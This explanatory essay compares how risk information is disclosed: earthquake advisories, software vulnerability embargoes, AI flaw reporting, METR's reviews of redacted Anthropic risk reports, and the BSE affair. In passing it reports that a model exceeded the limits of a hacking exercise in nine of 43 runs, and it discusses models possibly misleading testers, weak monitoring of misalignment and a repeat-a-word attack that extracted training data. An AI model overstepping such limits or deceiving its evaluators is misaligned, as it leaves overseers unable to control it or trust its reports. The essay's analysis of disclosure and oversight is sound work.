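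The Japanese surveys are inconclusive. After the August advisory, the share of people who said they would take a given precaution next time fell for most precautions, at every probability Ohtani and Hayashi asked about. But more people said they would check their emergency kit, and at low probabilities the share who would do nothing fell by nearly ten percentage points. What people say they will do is also a poor guide to what they actually do. In 2023, nearly 60% said they would check their kit if the chance of an earthquake were 80%. Only about a quarter did so in 2024, when the real chance was far lower but many people thought it was high.

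If an advisory gives a 1% chance of an earthquake and that estimate is accurate, about 99 of every 100 such advisories will pass without one, so the absence of an earthquake doesn't make an advisory wrong. People may still remember these advisories as false alarms, and it would take dozens of them to check the forecast against events. Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025) reports that the government urged people to stay prepared when the December advisory expired.

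The northern coast had a second advisory four months later, on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. Rikuzentakata, a coastal city, surveyed 1,000 residents, and 47% replied. *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表* (菅野, 2026), a local newspaper report, says that about 58% had already known of the advisory system, up from 39% in the city's survey after the December advisory, and that 90% wanted it to continue. But 31% had done nothing, and only 25% had followed the advisory's request to stay ready to flee at once. The city's disaster chief, Yoshio Nakamura, expects people to get used to the advisories and is watching whether they make a habit of checking their supplies or of doing nothing.

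## What does software vulnerability disclosure show about telling insiders first?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit, for instance to steal data or take control of a computer. Unlike an earthquake advisory, a public report of a vulnerability can make the harm it warns about more likely, so security researchers have argued for decades about who should hear of a vulnerability first. In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software) and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. In full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details immediately.

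### From report to publication

curl is free software for transferring data, built into a vast number of devices and programs. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out what happens when someone finds a serious flaw:

1. *Report.* The finder submits the flaw through a private website that only a few trusted people can read.
2. *Confirmation.* The security team investigates, then either accepts the report or explains why it rejects it.
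3. *Embargo and fix.* Everyone involved keeps the flaw private until a release is ready, while the team repairs a private copy of the code.
4. *Early warning.* At most seven days before the release, the team tells the groups that package curl for Linux and similar operating systems.
5. *Publication.* The team releases the fixed version with a description of the flaw, and later publishes the original report.

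The team also publishes the reports it rejected, so a report becomes public even if the finder was wrong. But the disclosure schemes for AI evaluations would not automatically release a tentative finding.

### Does the threat of publication speed up fixes?

Defenders of full disclosure distrust the wait before publication. In a 2007 essay, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that vendors had ignored private reports until researchers began to publish. Attackers may also know about a flaw already, in which case secrecy only stops users from protecting themselves. Scott Culp of Microsoft had argued the opposite in 2001, accusing researchers who published working attack code of arming people who write computer worms. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) cites a finding that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. Some of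 those attacks may have begun before publication, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks publication caused.

Publication seems to make vendors release patches faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance each day of finishing the patch for a secret flaw, half of such flaws would be patched after about 69 days. If disclosure raised that chance to 2.5%, half would be patched after about 27 days.

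That estimate concerns flaws that had become public. The best-known test of a mere threat to publish comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. For more than a decade, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team now gives vendors 90 days. If a vendor fixes a flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, unless the vendor commits to a fix within another 14 days. For a flaw reported on 1 March and fixed on 20 April, the details would appear on 20 May. If no fix were coming, they would appear on 30 May. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

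By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that were valid or fixed, and had published 95 of them before users had a patch. Schoen (2022) reports that vendors' average time to fix the team's findings fell from about 80 days to 52 in three years. The team did not assign deadlines at random, and its choice of targets changed over the period, so other causes may have contributed to the drop. Schoen also warns that vendors may treat these reports as a special case because they know the team will publish. Deadlines are meant to have this effect, but it makes the figures a poor guide to how vendors handle ordinary reports. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, shortened its own deadline from 180 to 120 days, and eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that vendors adapted quickly.

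Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because turning a report into a reliable attack takes skill, and anyone with that skill could find other flaws. The argument is weaker now that AI supplies some of the skill. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, can find a flaw and write a working attack with little human guidance, according to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

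### Announcing that a flaw exists

Project Zero used to say nothing publicly about a flaw until it released the details. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces each flaw within about a week of reporting it, giving the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). The team still withholds everything about how the flaw works, so Willis doesn't consider the notice a blueprint for attackers.

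The trial is mainly for companies that build products from other companies' parts. When a chip maker fixes its driver software, phone makers still have to add the fix to their own updates, and they may not know it is coming. With the early notice, they know to ask the chip maker about it.

It also lets outsiders measure how long a vendor takes to fix a vulnerability. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) searched public records on more than 3,700 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, and none showed when the vendor had received the report. Google Project Zero's public *reporting transparency* list includes that date. On 3 November 2026, the list showed 44 open reports within their deadlines and six past them. Five of the six concerned Google's own products, and two of those had been open for 231 days. In a comment on *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), a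 reader, Ian McKellar, observed that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products, so the team's credibility depends on holding Google to the same standard.

The list is less informative about the trial's main aim. For most of the flaws fixed in 2026, it gives the first date on which a user's device is known to be protected as "Unknown".

An AI developer could copy the format by announcing that a test of a certain model had produced an unexplained result on 1 March and that it would report its conclusions by 30 May. Outsiders would know that a question was open, and the developer would find it harder to drop the matter quietly. It could do this without describing an attack method.

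But announcing a vulnerability before releasing its details works in software partly because the announcement is unsurprising. Project Zero points out that all complex software contains vulnerabilities, so the news that someone has found another one in Android is neither alarming nor of much use to an attacker. "Possible deception in a new model" would be alarming, and a bare notice would leave out what a reader needs to judge it, including how often such results turn out to be real. Announcing a finding without its details is a good way to handle dangerous information, but it could make misunderstanding worse unless the notice also explained that rate.

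### Who was left out

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use for encryption. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords. A Google researcher found it, and Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April 2014. *The Sydney Morning Herald* later reported that the web-security company CloudFlare had repaired its systems before the public knew, while Yahoo and Amazon's cloud business had no warning. OpenSSL brought publication forward to 7 April after a Finnish company, Codenomicon, independently found the same flaw, because a second discovery made a leak more likely. For a short time afterwards, strangers could extract Yahoo users' passwords. Thieves also used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

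Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processors, which are much harder to repair than software. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about them in June 2017 and made a rare exception to its deadline, so the flaws were not published until 216 days after the report. Large cloud companies and operating-system makers prepared fixes in secret. Several smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news, as did the US government's computer emergency team, because Intel had not told it.

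Leaving out experts also led to bad advice. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, was not in the group either. In its first public notice, it advised people to replace their processors, but it soon changed this advice to installing updates.

The secret came out without anyone deliberately leaking it. Linux developers work in public, so observers noticed an urgent, oddly unexplained change to how the system handles memory. In late December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that his company's chips did not need the change, and his explanation pointed to the cause. *The Register* published the story on 2 January 2018, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days earlier than planned.

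Fixes often reveal the flaws they repair. Schoen found that repairs to WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, were publicly visible for an average of 61 days before users received them. Project Zero now refuses by default to share its reports with third parties under embargo. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave insiders a tool for finding flaws, rather than a list of flaws, by letting a group of large American firms use Claude Mythos Preview before others could. Mosk compared these firms with technology firms in China and Russia, which were not eligible. The chosen firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about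 two-thirds, from 1.4%. But the number exploited did not change, so the lower share largely reflects the extra disclosures, and attacks may not have become less common.

The arrangement also affected people outside it. Once the project began, independent researchers who had previously studied only the chosen firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and roughly 2.5 times as many in other vendors' software. Those vendors gained some attention from skilled people but still had no access to the model. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic picked the firms for their importance and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

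### What curl does with doubtful reports

Most vulnerability reports are wrong or at least exaggerated, so security teams triage them, checking and ranking each one before warning anyone else. A false report takes some of the team's time but doesn't alarm the public. This system depends on having enough people to check the reports.

AI-written reports overwhelmed the small team at curl. Many of those sent during 2025 were invented. LWN describes how Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, responded. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

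In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by spring the junk reports had stopped and about 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all involved AI. Developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects told him they saw the same trend. The better reports made the team's work harder because a good report takes longer to assess than an obviously false one.

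Stenberg's later posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describe how the team coped. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July. From 26 October, it asked people to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, before anyone had confirmed them. Only flaws that might be of high or critical severity stay private. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit the minor flaws. In return, anyone can help assess a report, suggest a fix or dispute the team's verdict.

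The first large test came on 5 November, when an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs. The suggested fix in the last one would have created the weakness it described. So 41 of the 45 claims (91%) found something that needed fixing, but only five (11%) were right about the security risk. The team had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure. An AI agent can be wrongly flagged for deception in the same way, when it did what the transcript shows but had only mishandled a file.

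curl still keeps serious flaws secret. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher reported one that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A week before that release, Stenberg announced that it would fix a high-severity flaw and gave no details. Linux distributors and customers who pay for support were to hear more in advance. Everyone else got the details with the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report.

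In software, who sees a report first depends on how severe the flaw is, and there is little support for limiting a finding to experts because it may be wrong. A finder who is unsure how serious a flaw is can report it privately at first, but the team says it can quickly place more than 90% of submissions below "high". When a vendor rejects a report or refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. Vendors declined to fix 14 of the 376 flaws Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021.

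### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Researchers have already applied a software-style disclosure deadline to an AI flaw. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later.

Most AI developers had no clear procedure for handling reports of flaws in their models, and some flaws affect several companies' models. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Finders would report flaws on a standard form, making them easier to reproduce and triage. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not only security weaknesses, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to all the developers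 and other parties it might concern. This would help prevent a repeat of Spectre, where some of those who needed to know were never told, but the centre would still have to decide whom to tell.

Someone who finds a flaw may also have nobody to coordinate with, for example because the company that made the product has closed. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* suggests that if the flaw is dangerous, the finder may choose to tell only an emergency response team or a trusted community. This is the software practice closest to permanently telling only experts, and it applies where publication would help attackers and no fix is coming.

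A suspected tendency in a model is harder to handle through this system. Testers can usually confirm a software flaw with a short script that triggers it, but a model may misbehave in only some runs. Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of its hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs. If that 21% were the true rate, a developer who repeated the test ten times would have about a 9% chance of seeing no violation. Rarer behaviour would be even easier to miss. A developer could therefore honestly report that it had failed to reproduce a finding that was correct.

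A flaw in an AI model may also have no patch. Developers can retrain the model, but this may suppress the behaviour only in the situations they test. If people have downloaded the model, nobody can update every copy. At the Def Con hacker conference in 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The organisers paid for findings that showed a need to change the model's documentation, according to Sean McGregor and colleagues. Corrected documentation can help, but only if users can read it, whereas a software patch can protect users who never hear of the flaw.

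The main reason for an embargo also doesn't always apply. Vendors get time because attackers could use the details before a fix exists. The same reasoning applies to a method for defeating a model's safeguards, the weaknesses kept in the Frontier Model Forum's private tier, and the blind spots of a deepfake detector. But a faint sign that a model misled its testers is of little use to an attacker. A developer may still want a few weeks to check it, but if neither a patch nor a decisive test is possible, the check has no clear endpoint.

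A fixed deadline could limit how long only insiders know about a result. Project Zero publishes a flaw when its deadline passes, even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. An AI developer could commit to publishing each suspicion after 90 days and labelling it confirmed, rejected or unresolved. Many would probably be unresolved, and readers would need the number of runs, the test conditions and the record of earlier alerts to interpret them.

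## What did readers lose when evidence in AI risk reports was redacted?

AI developers redact evidence from their risk reports, which assess how likely a company's models are to cause a catastrophe. Unlike a software embargo, which normally ends when the finder publishes the details, these redactions may never expire. Readers usually can't tell how much the missing evidence matters. For Anthropic's reports there is some evidence, because METR, the evaluation group behind the time-horizon graph, has read material left out of the public versions and has published reviews since October 2025.

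Anthropic can redact evidence from its own report and, under some of its agreements with METR, could also redact evidence from METR's review. The table includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| METR's publication | What METR saw | Developer's control over what the public saw | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions; other material | Anthropic redacted its own report | Agreed with Anthropic's risk rating |
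| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report; other material | Anthropic redacted its own report | Agreed with the rating; evidence generally clear |
| May 2026: automated research, February report | Report; some internal evidence | Anthropic chose what to summarise | Agreed with the rating; evidence inadequate |
| *Frontier Risk Report*: AI agents inside four companies | Internal models; nonpublic evidence | Companies approved which nonpublic evidence METR could use | No important redactions except where noted |
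| October 2026: misalignment, August report | Internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither | Risk probably low; evidence far from adequate |
| November 2026: automated research, August report | Private report; extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact nonpublic information | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |
| November 2026: speed of research at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

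### Evidence can be missing without a redaction

In a 2025 report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". Sabotage meant harmful things a model does on its own initiative that help bring about a later catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without the redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and agreed with the rating. Other readers could not judge the redacted passages themselves, but they knew that an outside reviewer had read them and agreed with the rating.

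METR similarly received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic then supplied a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed that too, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match it (METR, 2026).

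A company can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D) was very low. Its argument relied on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster research and a survey of how staff used the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions. Yet much of the evidence was not public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

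METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative one in the report's summary of the survey. METR also thought the survey revealed little about the risk because it had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Outsiders could follow that reasoning, but readers who saw only the summary had no way to catch the miscount.

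For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved which nonpublic evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control. METR told readers that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers who trust that statement can treat the published evidence as a fair basis for the findings. METR could not give the same assurance about its later work at Anthropic.

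### Examples that made the monitoring look weaker

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. It is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that misaligned models pose a low risk. Some are about the models, for instance that they probably can't do much harm covertly. Others are about whether Anthropic would limit the harm if a model did misbehave, and an appendix describes the monitoring meant to help.

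METR read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which contained examples that the public version left out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say these examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

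The redactions therefore made one part of the safety case look stronger than it was, even to a reader who understood every number in it. They may matter more for later models, because if limited capabilities are the main reason for expecting little harm, the quality of the monitoring becomes more important as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions. Anthropic's public report, however, still omitted the examples. METR's readers learned that the examples counted against the monitoring, but not what had happened or how often.

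A review by Claude Mythos 5 raised a similar complaint. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code to check whether a draft of the report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", The Next Web reported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely removed an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract description. The review took 24 minutes and, as it acknowledged, an Anthropic model is hardly an independent judge of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic published the criticism, and the suggestion is practical because readers could learn what kind of failure occurred, and whether the monitoring caught it, without learning the technical details.

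### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the effect as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga also told investors, in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

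The private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR worked through the numbers in that version and found that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. The evaluators thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

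The difference matters because Anthropic had set a threshold at a twofold speedup. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its unredacted version, explains the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, the company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

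METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only "not yet" would probably have assumed that they had not crossed it.

The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, since 1.97 is less than two and the company believed the true figure was probably lower still. Readers of the public report could also see that Anthropic had become less confident in its rating of the risk from automated research, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models. They could not see that the true figure might be above the threshold of two. "Just below two, and possibly above it" would have taken no more space. Rivals would have learned little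 from it that the public wording had not already revealed, and nothing about how to speed up their own research.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff had examined internal data and interviewed employees, work equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. Chan and Huamani noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that most details about the technology and its risks had until then come from AI companies themselves.

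METR conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models.

METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names the allocation of computing power as one of three things the company wants to help the public track, and gives a snapshot of its own figures. METR's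 assessment gave readers no outside check on those figures.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's results depend on how it analyses those scores:

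| Basis for the estimate | Speed since October 2025 compared with before | Months of earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 24 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty varies. Changing those assumptions produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader who sees only "1.5 to 2.8" would therefore be overconfident that progress has sped up by at least half.

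METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, so the 1.4 figure, which includes competitors, could hide a real acceleration. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

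METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current increase, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading of METR's central figures, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

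### What could readers recover?

METR could not publish much of the reasoning behind these judgements. It told readers at the start of the assessment that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Its agreement with the company allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the items it could not discuss included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

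With this list, readers can work out which conclusions they have to take on trust. The evidence that progress has sped up is partly public, and the published AECI results cover roughly the same range as METR's overall judgement. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is much harder to check because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it. The outlook for next year is also hard to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so an outside expert can't look for one that METR overlooked.

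The scores that Anthropic did let METR publish were useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much less plausible. Readers learned this from a few extra points on a graph, without a description of how Anthropic trained the models.

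Mowshowitz also infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR's statement isn't enough to establish it. Evidence can be informative without favouring a higher number, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. With the material redacted, readers could not check METR's arithmetic, and they also lost the views of specialists outside both organisations, who might have interpreted it differently.

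Cotra's attempt to fill one gap shows how far an outsider can get. She wanted to know how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if the company's models are improving twice as fast. She treated capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms, so their growth rates add up. Let $c$ be the growth rate from compute and $s$ the growth rate from algorithms. If the total rate doubles while compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

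$$\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s}=2+\frac{c}{s}.$$

Cotra put this factor at about 2.5 if computing power had contributed half as much growth as algorithms, and about 3 if it had contributed equally. She widened the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and causes of the speed-up were uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra settled on roughly 10 times.

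Her result is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, but this is weak confirmation because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The calculation also depends on the ratio $c/s$, and Anthropic had redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that would help to determine it. Readers can at least see from METR's list which missing information would most improve the calculation.

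Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement could come partly from the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average pace over about 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had improved its models faster earlier, doubling the average would not be enough to cross the threshold.

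Some readers also misunderstood numbers that METR had published in full. METR said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it as a value for the current speed of progress. Mowshowitz labelled these numbers a confidence interval. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, turned them into a warning that progress could accelerate further by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The redactions did not prevent these mistakes, but clearer wording might have.

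### Competition, not misunderstanding

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and did not claim that the public would misread the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a company co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the same reason on X. According to Brinsa, he admitted that outsiders would find it harder to check METR's work, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

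This reason is partly about profit and partly about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and a document that helped every competitor speed up would work against that. The argument is plausible for redacting training methods and estimates of algorithmic progress. It is much less convincing for redacting an example of failed monitoring, unless the example also exposes valuable methods or a weakness that someone could exploit. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

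The redactions soon led to a dispute with the British Parliament. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and legal powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation. On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. According to Faisal, Byrne gave the company until 4 December to hand it over or justify each redaction.

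Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White's only explanation for the redactions was that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. The company would keep assessing this trade-off, but White gave no date for releasing anything.

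Byrne (2026) replied later that day in a letter with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it with the committee in confidence. The committee had to judge the risks to the country and needed the evidence to do so. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

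Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential access weakens Anthropic's case. METR had already read the material without it becoming public, and a committee of MPs does not compete with Anthropic. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and the MPs would probably need specialist help with evidence that METR itself found ambiguous, but neither objection appears in White's letter. Anthropic could have offered a compromise, such as letting the committee's advisers read the report under supervision or giving a separate reason for each redaction. The embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose would restrict redactions more tightly from the start.

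Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, but thought that the US Congress should see the full version and issue a subpoena, as the writer Kelsey Piper had suggested. Byrne's second letter asked Anthropic for a confidential copy by 11 December.

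## Who chooses the vetted experts, and how can that go wrong?

Anthropic let METR read evidence that it refused to show Byrne's committee, so the company under review was choosing its own reviewers. A company with that power can pick experts likely to agree with it. Experts chosen in good faith can still go wrong if they share the same background, if the group is too small for anyone to object, or if nobody sets a date for telling the public. The British government's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, had several of these faults, and a public inquiry spent two and a half years examining it.

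### Ten years of reassurance about beef

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and had probably caught it through exposure to BSE. For ten years the government had told people there was no evidence BSE could infect humans and that beef was safe. The BSE Inquiry (2000) found that the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. By September 2000 there had been more than 80 cases, and the inquiry noted that new ones seemed to be appearing more often.

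Officials had mostly believed their own reassurances. In February 1989 a working party of four scientists, chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood, advised that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. None of the four specialised in BSE's family of diseases. Their judgement was provisional, but officials quoted it for years as though it were settled. In November 1989 the government banned from human food the parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord.

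The ban made beef safer, but officials often didn't mention it when they said beef was safe. They also didn't tell people that some might have eaten infected meat before the ban, according to The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*. By September 1994 new research had significantly changed the scientific assessment of the risk, but the government went on reassuring the public for another 18 months. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports that at least some of those making public statements knew humans might already have been infected.

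Some of the reassurance came from the experts themselves. The Telegraph reported that the inquiry criticised Kenneth Calman, the chief medical officer from 1991 to 1998, for saying in 1993 and 1995 that beef was safe without making sure that this reflected his own view of the risk. Calman was both the expert and the spokesman, whereas in L'Aquila a spokesman had simplified what the experts thought.

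The BSE inquiry found that the government had not lied or put farmers' interests before consumers'. It had been "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction" because it thought the risk was remote (The Caterer, *Conservatives misjudged risks of BSE*). One witness described the reassurances as "leaning into the wind", meaning that officials were trying to balance alarmist news coverage. *Whitehall condemned over BSE* (Brown and Jones, 2000) quotes the inquiry's harsher description, "an approach whose object was sedation".

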